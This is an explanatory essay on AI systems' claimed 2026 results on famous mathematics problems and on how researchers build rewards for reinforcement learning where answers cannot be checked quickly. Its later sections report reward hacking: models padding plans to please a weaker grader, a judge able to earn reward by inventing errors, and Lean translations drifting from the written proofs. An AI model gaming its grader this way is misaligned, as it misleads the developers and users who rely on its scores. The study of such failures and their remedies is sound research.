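The models in those experiments were small, and people already knew the answers to most of the problems. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic ran far larger systems on problems that nobody had solved. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 10 August the company's model Claude had also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse.

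Google DeepMind had already succeeded with problems where a program can score partial progress. In its system AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs and a grader keeps the best ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the system on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several.

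The results that followed in the autumn were much larger, and they concern two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity $u$ of a fluid changes over time. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

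where $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity and $f$ is any external force. The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ can concentrate the motion in a small region, while $\nu\,\Delta u$ spreads it out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the concentration can win, so that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. They call this blow-up. A much simpler equation, $du/dt = u^2$, shows how it can happen. If $u$ starts at 1, the solution is $u = 1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t=1$.

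In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. A proof in either direction would settle the official problem. A proof that flows always stay smooth may assume that no external force acts, while a proof that blow-up occurs may include a smooth external force.

OpenAI almost certainly used that allowance in the proof it announced on 8 September. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced their own Navier–Stokes proof, which covers the equations without a force. Understanding AI describes it as stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI's proof would still answer the prize question as the institute posed it.

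Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents, all running on a model that the public can't use. The company said the effort began on 1 September, took about 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, according to *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026). If every agent ran throughout, the total was about 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent running for about a century.

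The agents didn't have to start from nothing. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups with a smooth force, and Buckmaster credits them with the key ideas. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and a Fields medallist, explains their method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). Write the equation of motion as $N(u)=f$, and suppose that a slowly varying flow $u_{lo}$ solves it with the force $f_{lo}$. Now add a rapidly oscillating correction $u_{hi}$. The new flow needs an extra force of

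$$f_{hi} = N(u_{lo}+u_{hi}) - N(u_{lo}).$$

The mathematician has to find a correction that is large but makes this difference almost zero, then repeat the step with finer and finer oscillations, each starting closer to the moment of blow-up. The corrections add up to an infinite velocity, while the extra forces are so small that their sum stays smooth.

Alpöge and Buckmaster had been extending this method with a lot of help from AI. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, they posted blow-up proofs for three simpler fluid equations, all with a smooth force, along with Lean versions that anyone could check. Tao thought their variant was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. They had called an earlier draft "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics", and Tao reports that outside events forced them to publish before the papers were ready.

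OpenAI denied Buckmaster's account of how the company's work began and gave a conflicting one. Understanding AI also mentions allegations that the company bullied the two mathematicians. The public record doesn't settle who was right. The dispute matters less to the question of novelty than it might seem, because the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was already public, and Tao's comments show that experts expected it to work. OpenAI's agents did very difficult work, but they followed an approach that people had already laid out.

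### A checked theorem and an unchecked explanation

OpenAI later published a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies at least two places where the argument Lean checked differs from the one in the written proof.

The first example comes from school algebra. Someone claims that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$, because it equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The claim is true, but the correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. GPT-6 Astra was given the faulty argument and asked for a Lean version, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Lean accepted that proof, although the original argument was wrong.

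One of their examples from the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an equation $N\varphi = F$ on a two-dimensional surface, where $N$ now stands for differentiation in a fixed direction. To solve it, one breaks $F$ into waves of different frequencies $k$ and divides each wave by a number that may be small. This can multiply the size of a wave by about $|k|$. Taking $m$ derivatives of the answer multiplies it by another $|k|^m$. If $F$ has $m+4$ well-behaved derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$, so the product shrinks like

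$$|k|^{m}\cdot|k|\cdot|k|^{-(m+4)} = |k|^{-3}.$$

In two dimensions that is fast enough for the waves to have a finite sum, so four extra derivatives suffice. The written proof uses this argument, but the Lean proof assumes five extra derivatives and so proves a weaker estimate.

The other discrepancy is larger and occurs in a step towards proving that two flows are identical. Both versions bound the effect of a pressure difference, but the Lean version uses a different chain of inequalities and reaches a different bound, which depends on a quantity that doesn't appear in the written bound.

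Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that mathematicians still have to referee it in the usual way. They explain that such mismatches arise because an AI system translating a proof keeps revising the Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that procedure favours staying close to the original. Similarly, a reward for passing Lean can train a model to find proofs of true theorems, but it gives no credit for explaining them correctly.

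As of late November, Lean had accepted OpenAI's theorem, but the written argument still needed human review. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize. Nobody could collect it soon anyway, because the rules, as summarised in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance of the solution.

The stronger proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster starts instead with a computer's approximation to a flow that repeats itself on ever smaller scales, Tao says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Suppose that each repetition is half the size of the last and twice as fast. It then takes a quarter of the time, so the repetitions last 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 4/3 units of time. The proof then shows that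 an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. Tao calls this one of the expected paths to the result. Their paper is readable but still needs a proper rewrite. It comes with a Lean proof, though Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported just after the announcement that nobody outside the team had yet checked the claim.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of further results from the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Reported totals differ because sources count different things. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) counts manuscripts, while Understanding AI gives 706 significant results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

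Dividing any of these counts by the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model would not give a success rate, because one result may account for several manuscripts and a manuscript may settle only part of a problem. OpenAI also chose the problems, and a different choice could have produced many more or far fewer results.

The release is still useful evidence because the results seem to have taken so little effort. The Navier–Stokes proof needed 10,000 agents, whereas the average October result, by OpenAI's account, needed only the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A system with poor judgement about what to try would be unlikely to solve research problems with so little effort, however good its grader. The October results therefore fit the optimists' account of trained intuition better than a proof found by a huge search would. However, the effort may have varied widely between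 results. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, did not follow the standard procedure, so the most striking results may have taken more effort than the average suggests.

Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even a Lean file that runs successfully needs further checks. Its definitions might differ from the ones mathematicians use, for instance, so that it proves an easier statement than it appears to. Torres reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, noted on 12 November that nobody had yet run the strictest tests on many of the October results. Until someone does, the release shows that the model can produce many proofs, but not exactly how many are right.

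### Claude's August result on the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

The sum runs over all whole numbers and the product only over primes, so the function carries information about how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which they picture as points in a plane. The extended function equals zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all those other zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part of $s$ is 1/2. If so, the primes deviate from their expected frequency as little as possible.

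Computers have checked trillions of zeros, and all of those lie on the line. Other research tries to prove that at least a certain share of all the zeros do. People had gradually raised this proven minimum to 41.6 percent, and in August 2026 Claude raised it to 67.2 percent.

The attempt began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none worked, and Sumner asked it to try again. This time it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, called subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

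Anthropic also reports what each subagent contributed. Two developed the main mathematical ideas, 13 supplied ideas to those two, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The other 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, so most attempts to find an idea were unsuccessful even with a strong model.

The proof combines recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The proof uses a quadratic form, a rule that assigns a number to every function in a certain space. Zeros on the line lead to positive numbers, and zeros off it lead to negative ones. Claude then applied an inequality to the form's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the form doesn't vanish.

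The simplest inequality of this kind needs only two totals. If a symmetric matrix $A$ has the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$, then

$$\text{rank}(A) \geq \frac{(\lambda_1+\cdots+\lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\cdots+\lambda_n^2}.$$

With eigenvalues of 3, 3, 2 and −1, the right-hand side is $49/23$, or about 2.1, so the rank must be at least 3. The actual rank is 4. The inequality gives a lower bound on the number of directions without finding each one, much as Claude's proof counts zeros on the line without locating them.

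While Alpöge and his Anthropic colleague Ralph Furman checked the proof, Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Raising the share of zeros covered doesn't bring a proof of the full hypothesis much closer, because even a proof that covered 100 percent of them in this sense could leave exceptions. Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

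### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis by a different method. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of serious work to 6 October, the breakthrough to 15 November and the final, more general result to 16 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that the timeline in Alpöge's note begins with a result related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on 6 October. OpenAI's AI research therefore seems to have helped prompt Anthropic's within weeks.

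Stepanov had found a way to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis for curves in a simpler number system. His method limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can be zero at no more than 1,000 points. If it vanishes ten times over at each point, as $(x-a)^{10}$ does at $a$, then there can be no more than 100 points. In general, with degree $D$ and multiplicity $m$, the number of points $N$ satisfies

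$$N \leq \frac{D}{m}.$$

High multiplicity is therefore what makes the method powerful. One tests for it by differentiating the polynomial, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent.

Alpöge says he had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, one of them already new and surprising, and that he guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. He says Claude then far outpaced him. In the passages that thezvi quotes, he says Claude proposed a chain of many theta lifts, constructions that each turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. Each lift would play the part of one degree of multiplicity. To study the primes up to a number $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$.

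Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought Alpöge played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore. In a newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". So Claude received much more steering than in August, when a non-mathematician mostly sent encouragement. The main accounts give dates for the work but not the amount of computing it took.

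### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.) They confirmed four things:

1. The hypothesis as written in Mathlib is the one mathematicians mean. Experts had reviewed that definition before anyone had a proof.
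2. The code runs without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The theorem at the end is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two separate programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid according to several proof checkers written by different people.

The last check guards against a fault in Lean itself. Lean's kernel, the small program that determines whether each step is valid, could have a bug. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that independent versions of the kernel in other programming languages are unlikely to share it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also looked for hidden assumptions. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the Mathlib files match the official ones byte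 for byte.

Before these checks finished, James Maynard of the University of Oxford, another Fields medallist, said he was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct. It is now hard to see where an error could be. The theorem covers the zeta function and a related family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not every proposed generalisation. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, more because of its rules on publication and waiting time than because of any known doubt.

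News reports also repeated a figure of more than 250,000 pages, which is unreliable because sources disagree about what it counts. Torres describes it as the length of written versions of the proof, while Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to all the output of Alpöge's work with AI. Under either description, the figure doesn't show how long the proof needs to be. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the shorter version also passed every check, including those by six different kernels.

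A shorter file still doesn't explain the argument. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for human readers. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 numbered statements in classical language but proves none of them outright, so anyone who wants to follow the whole argument still has to read the Lean code for the hardest parts.

(Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished 940-page proof on the same day, which he had written without AI over almost 12 years. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral supervisor, called it credible and without major gaps, but readers using AI models reported problems within hours.)

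### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

All of these results answer questions that people had already asked, so none counts as a new question on the scale used here. Claude's August result comes closest, because Claude set out to prove the whole hypothesis and instead improved a bound on the share of zeros. Recognising which part of a task is achievable takes some judgement, but mathematicians had been working on that bound for decades.

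The two Navier–Stokes proofs appear to use known methods, though applying them was exceptionally difficult. In both cases, experts had already identified the strategy and expected it to succeed. Some individual steps may still be inventions, which a stricter reader could call new methods. The August result uses a modestly new method, since nobody had seen that Bombieri's work and the more recent papers could be combined in this way.

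The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a much stronger claim to be a new-method solution. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the problem because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between seemingly unrelated areas. On first impression, he thought Alpöge's proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to the study of symmetry. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Their comments suggest a new connection more than a new type of mathematics. Sutherland called the result "an historic moment", and Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed what its ideas might make possible, but these first reactions came before anyone understood the proof in detail.

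It is not yet clear whether the proof also contains a conceptual leap. If the chain of theta lifts proves to be a general replacement for multiplicity, number theorists may start asking questions that would have made no sense before. Such a general technique would also meet the standard Aschieri set in July, when he argued that AI had not yet produced one. If the chain only works for this family of functions, or if the shortened proof doesn't need it, the proof will remain a remarkable answer to an old question. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a further generalisation of the hypothesis, but that alone would not be a new way of seeing number theory.

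Claude's suggestion comes close to meeting RAND's criterion of an idea that a person can grasp in words and build on. Alpöge could state it in a sentence and thought it would astonish other mathematicians. But the idea made sense only within an approach that he had helped to set up, so it's hard to say how much of the insight was his and how much was Claude's.

Some mathematicians object that results like these miss the purpose of the subject. In September Tao called solving famous problems "only a proxy goal" for developing understanding, and said that without understanding, even the Navier–Stokes problem matters much less than popular accounts suggest. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. Alpöge accepts that parts of the proof are outside his expertise.

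The same disagreement lies behind comparisons with chess. Buckmaster called the September result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world champion. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way many people say chess was. A chess program only has to win, but if the aim of mathematics is understanding, a proof that nobody can follow achieves only the part of that aim that Lean can reward.

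This objection may weaken with time. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have already written a readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI had announced a proof of blow-up for the same equations in September, so the new proof's contribution is partly its clarity. The Riemann proof also shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days. If AI systems become good at simplifying proofs as well as finding them, mathematicians may gain understanding later rather than lose it. However, only readers can judge whether an explanation has helped, so a program can't measure this the way it can count a proof's lines.

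### How much credit reinforcement learning deserves

It matters for the forecasts whether these systems succeeded because of reinforcement learning, but the companies have published very little that would help anyone find out. Anthropic's account of the August result describes the prompts, subagents and tokens in detail, but doesn't mention reinforcement learning. OpenAI's statement that its internal model is more capable than GPT-6 Astra doesn't explain what made it so.

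A direct test would compare a base model with the trained model, using the same prompts, tools and number of agents. It could also compare versions saved at different stages of training. The experiments on small models described earlier did roughly this, but nothing comparable is public for the systems of 2026, so the available evidence can only suggest which factors mattered in each case.

Training on text mattered. Claude's August proof depends on combining published results, and the Riemann proof draws on half a century of number theory that few people know in full. Claude could also look up papers, and it downloaded 54 to check that its August result was new. But training on text may also have held it back. Anthropic suggests Claude was pessimistic at first partly because its training had taught it how hard open problems are and how limited AI models were.

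Search mattered too, though perhaps less than the size of the Navier–Stokes effort suggests. The August result came only after 650 failed ideas, and two of some 60 subagents developed the main ideas. The October results suggest a smaller role for search, since most reportedly needed one prompt and a moderate amount of computing. They are the best evidence that the model itself had good judgement, but they can't show how much of that judgement came from reinforcement learning and how much from reading an enormous amount of mathematics.

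Human direction ranged from almost none to a great deal. In October, people mainly chose the problems and wrote the prompts. For the Riemann hypothesis, an expert worked with Claude for about six weeks and chose the setting in which the decisive ideas appeared. Sumner's encouragement in August is harder to classify because it contained no mathematics, but the work might have ended after the first 650 ideas without it.

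The companies also decided which results to make public. Anthropic hasn't said how many other famous problems its staff gave to Claude without success, and OpenAI's figure of 4,000 problems covers only one project. Commercial considerations can also affect when results are announced. According to Mint, Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the proof, because the company was about to make news with its stock-market debut.

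Independent checkers have confirmed the theorem, so none of this casts doubt on it. It does affect the account of how Claude found the proof, because that account comes mainly from an Anthropic employee. Alpöge says Claude made tens of suggestions as striking as the one about $\sqrt{X}$. Full records of their sessions would show how many other suggestions he had to reject, and how often he had already pointed Claude towards the right one.

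## Whether a reward can be built where no quick check exists

Alpöge could tell that some of Claude's suggestions were worth pursuing before there was any proof for Lean to check. In most of science, reinforcement learning would need a grader that can make similar early judgements, because experiments are slow and a theory can take decades to confirm. Researchers have tried four substitutes for a program that checks the answer: another model's judgement, a list of written criteria, a prediction of what scientists will value, and a measurement.

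The main experiments date from November 2025 to March 2026 and mostly used small or medium-sized models. A stronger model would presumably make a better judge, so the scores are already outdated. The findings about how training went wrong are more likely to hold for newer models.

### A model as the judge

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a simple program to compare, such as equations and matrices. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge. The small model made 16 attempts at each problem, a much larger model marked each attempt right or wrong, and the judge learned by reinforcement learning to give the same marks. The small model was then trained on 3,000 problems, making eight attempts at each. The judge reasoned about each attempt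 and scored it without a reference answer, and GRPO used the scores as rewards.

The small model's average on five sets of competition problems rose from 35.2 to 43.4 percent. It reached 41.9 percent with a 32-billion-parameter judge that had no special training, and 38.8 percent when it judged its own attempts. So a model can improve a little by judging its own work, but training the small judge on its own answers brought no further gain. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to be clearly more capable than the model it judges.

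These problems still have right answers, even if a program can't check them. A written proof is harder to grade because every step has to be sound. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to score sample proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they were fatally flawed. They then trained a judge model to predict those scores, giving it a reward of $1-|s'-s|$ when it predicted $s'$ and the expert had given $s$.

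The judge could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while reporting errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to check whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's score. The average quality of the error reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The improvement may be overstated, because the second judge was also used to measure it.

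The model that writes the proofs had to assess its own work too. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z,$$

where $R_Y$ is the judge's score for the proof and $R_Z$ measures how accurate the self-assessment is. A worthless proof presented as perfect earns 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, and a perfect proof correctly described earns 1. The model therefore gains by admitting errors, and gains much more by correcting them before it finishes.

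As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues had the first judge examine each new proof many times and used the second judge to confirm the errors it reported. This produced new training labels for the first judge, and in the last two rounds of training it replaced human labelling entirely.

With a large search, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded those proofs, so the results don't depend on the judge's grades. This is good evidence that a model can replace Lean as the checker on contest problems. A model can also give credit for a correct explanation in ordinary language, which Lean can't. But the hardest Olympiad problems were still difficult for this system, and research proofs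 are longer and draw on less familiar mathematics.

### Criteria written in advance

An experienced scientist can often list what a good research plan must contain, even though a plan isn't simply right or wrong. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract such lists from published papers. For each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, one model wrote down the researchers' goal and drafted criteria that a valid plan should meet, and another cut the list to ten.

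The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the criteria. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general rules, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the fraction of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan was too long or in the wrong format. The criteria allow a model to grade its own copy usefully, because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing the plan.

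For 100 goals, 25 experts then compared the plans the model wrote before and after training, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Nobody carried out the plans, but the experts judged the new ones sounder and more likely to produce good results. They preferred the new plans for clarity only 44 percent of the time and for feasibility only 36 percent, so the plans had become more thorough but also more complicated.

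The method's weakness is that its criteria come from people who had already solved the problem. For example, one goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools, and one criterion required a trial-and-error method, as in the original paper. A plan that used a better method would have failed that criterion. An unsolved problem has no such paper, so someone would have to guess what the solution must contain. Goel and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they leave it to human researchers to decide which goals are new and valuable.

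### Predicting what scientists will value

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to automate that decision too. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, each with two papers from the same field and period, one of which had far more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one, receiving a reward of 1 if it chose the more cited paper.

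Training raised the best judge's accuracy on 1,000 test pairs from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. An answer counted only if the judge gave the same one when the order of the papers was swapped. Accuracy was 83.1 percent on papers from 2025, after the training period, so it did not come only from exposure to which papers had become famous. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics.

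Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge of this kind to train a model that proposes ideas. The model was given a highly cited paper and suggested several follow-up projects. The judge compared every pair of suggestions, and each suggestion's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. With four suggestions, one that beat two of the other three would get 2/3.

In a vote by three other language models, the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat the original model's in 81.5 percent of cases. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was still 73 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against any reasonable judge, and the taste learned from citations added a modest amount. Nobody tested the ideas by experiment, and the three voting models may favour the same kinds of ideas as the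 judge.

Citations also measure popularity within a limited time. Mathematicians ignored Grassmann's work on linear algebra for decades, so a judge trained on the citations of the 1850s would have learned to give it a low score. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential late. Their task makes this problem worse because it asks for follow-ups to highly cited recent papers, and such a follow-up is unlikely to overturn the field that cites the original.

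*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes learning from another record, the prestige of the journals that published each piece of work. It reports that leading models performed close to chance when they judged work using only written criteria. In Tong and colleagues' test, by contrast, GPT-5.4 picked the more cited paper 81.6 percent of the time without special training. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but predicting which topics will attract citations may be easier than telling good work from bad.

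### A measurement as the reward

A reward based on a measurement doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, separately on each problem. The model wrote a program, a computer ran it, and the reward was calculated from the result, for example as the inverse of the running time. Training ran for 50 rounds of 512 attempts each, saving promising solutions as starting points for later attempts. A run cost about $500.

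Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the average attempt, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore weighted an attempt with reward $R$ by

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta R}},$$

and, apart from a restraint on how far the model could move, used $w-1$ as its advantage. Suppose four attempts have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and $\beta$ is 2. GRPO would give them advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3, so it would encourage the third attempt as well as the fourth. The new rule gives about −1.0, −0.9, −0.5 and +2.5, which encourages only the best one.

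One of the problems, from Erdős, is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size so that, when each member of the second set is subtracted from each member of the first, no single difference occurs too often. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce no difference more than once. For large $n$, mathematicians had shown that the most common difference need not occur more than about $0.380927n$ times. AlphaEvolve had lowered this figure to 0.380924, and the new method lowered it to 0.380876. The same model without the extra training reached 0.380906 in 25,600 attempts, so part of the improvement came from search alone.

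Training mattered much more in a competition to speed up a calculation that AlphaFold uses. On one type of chip, the trained model's program took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human program and 9,220 for the best of 25,600 attempts without training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried, including the failures. The method set no record on a second inequality and did not beat the best human entry in another programming contest.

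A reward based on a measurement doesn't account for anything the measurement leaves out. The competition's organisers noted that the winning program stored some numbers at low precision. The rules allowed this, but it might cause errors in full-scale use.

The paper defines a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the best one known. If the score were accuracy, Copernicus's model would not have counted as a discovery, because it predicted the planets' positions only about as well as Ptolemy's. The definition suits problems for which someone has already chosen the right score.

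Cost is the other limit. The 25,600 attempts cost $500, or about two cents each. If each attempt needed a $100 laboratory test, testing all of them would cost $2.56 million and might take years. A simulation is much cheaper, but it can only reward ideas that work within the rules its programmers wrote. Goel and colleagues consider accurate simulators infeasible in fields such as medicine, which is one reason they used written criteria.

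### When a model learns to please its judge

Training exploits whatever raises the score, including the grader's consistent mistakes. To measure this, Goel and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, mark the same plans as the training grader. Both sets of marks rose at first, but from about step 120 the training grader's kept rising while the stronger model's began to diverge. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the weaker grader. Its marks for economy also rose, while the stronger model's fell. The human experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that the stronger model was right.

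Aggarwal and colleagues found that training a model with a mediocre grader can be worse than not training it. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model three times on problems with complex answers, changing only the grader that compared each answer with the reference answer.

| Grader | Agreement with people on disputed answers | Model's average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.3% |
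| Rule-based program | 6% | 16.3% |
| Small model built for checking answers | 83% | 9.5% |
| Large general-purpose model | 95% | 31.8% |

The second column makes the rule-based program look worse than it is, because it covers 168 cases chosen because the program disagreed with a strong model. More surprisingly, the small checking model agreed with people 83 percent of the time, yet training with it made the model being trained worse. About one in six of the answers it accepted in the test were wrong, compared with one in 35 for the large model. The model being trained may have learned to produce the kinds of wrong answers that the small checking model accepted, though Aggarwal and colleagues did not show this directly. When the answers were mostly simple numbers, all three graders gave similar results.

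Researchers have tested several remedies:

- Stop early. Goel and colleagues used the plan-writing model from step 100, before the two sets of marks diverged.
- Check the judge. The second judge in DeepSeekMath-V2 made it harder to earn a reward by inventing errors.
- Train the judge on the right mistakes. In Aggarwal and colleagues' first experiment, judges trained on other models' answers led to scores of 41.1 and 40.4 percent, slightly below the 41.9 percent from an untrained judge. The judge trained on the small model's own answers led to 43.4 percent.
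- Compare attempts with each other. On difficult open-ended requests, a small model that scored its attempts one at a time won 5.3 percent of comparisons with a reference model, against 6.4 percent before training. When it compared every pair of attempts, the figure rose to 8.5 percent, and with every group of three, to 10.1 percent. The margins of error are about one point.

Stopping early works only if a better grader is available to show when to stop. Goel and colleagues point out that the developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as a grader and would need human experts. All the remedies make it harder for a model to exploit its judge, but they don't show that the judge would recognise a good idea that breaks with everything it has learned from.

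### Random errors and shared errors

A judge can often be wrong and still be useful. In Goel and colleagues' study, the majority verdict of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts' verdict on individual research plans (0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Over many plans, the models' marks still pointed in the same direction as the experts' preferences.

Suppose a judge is right 60 percent of the time. It approves 60 percent of good ideas and 40 percent of bad ones, and its mistakes on different ideas are independent. A model has two approaches to a subject. Of the ideas that the first approach produces, 30 percent are good, and of those from the second, 10 percent. The judge will approve

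$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 46\%$$

of the ideas from the first approach and 42 percent of those from the second. Nobody could see that difference in a handful of ideas. With about 1,230 ideas from each approach, though, the first has a 98 percent chance of coming out ahead. A perfect judge would need only about 30 from each.

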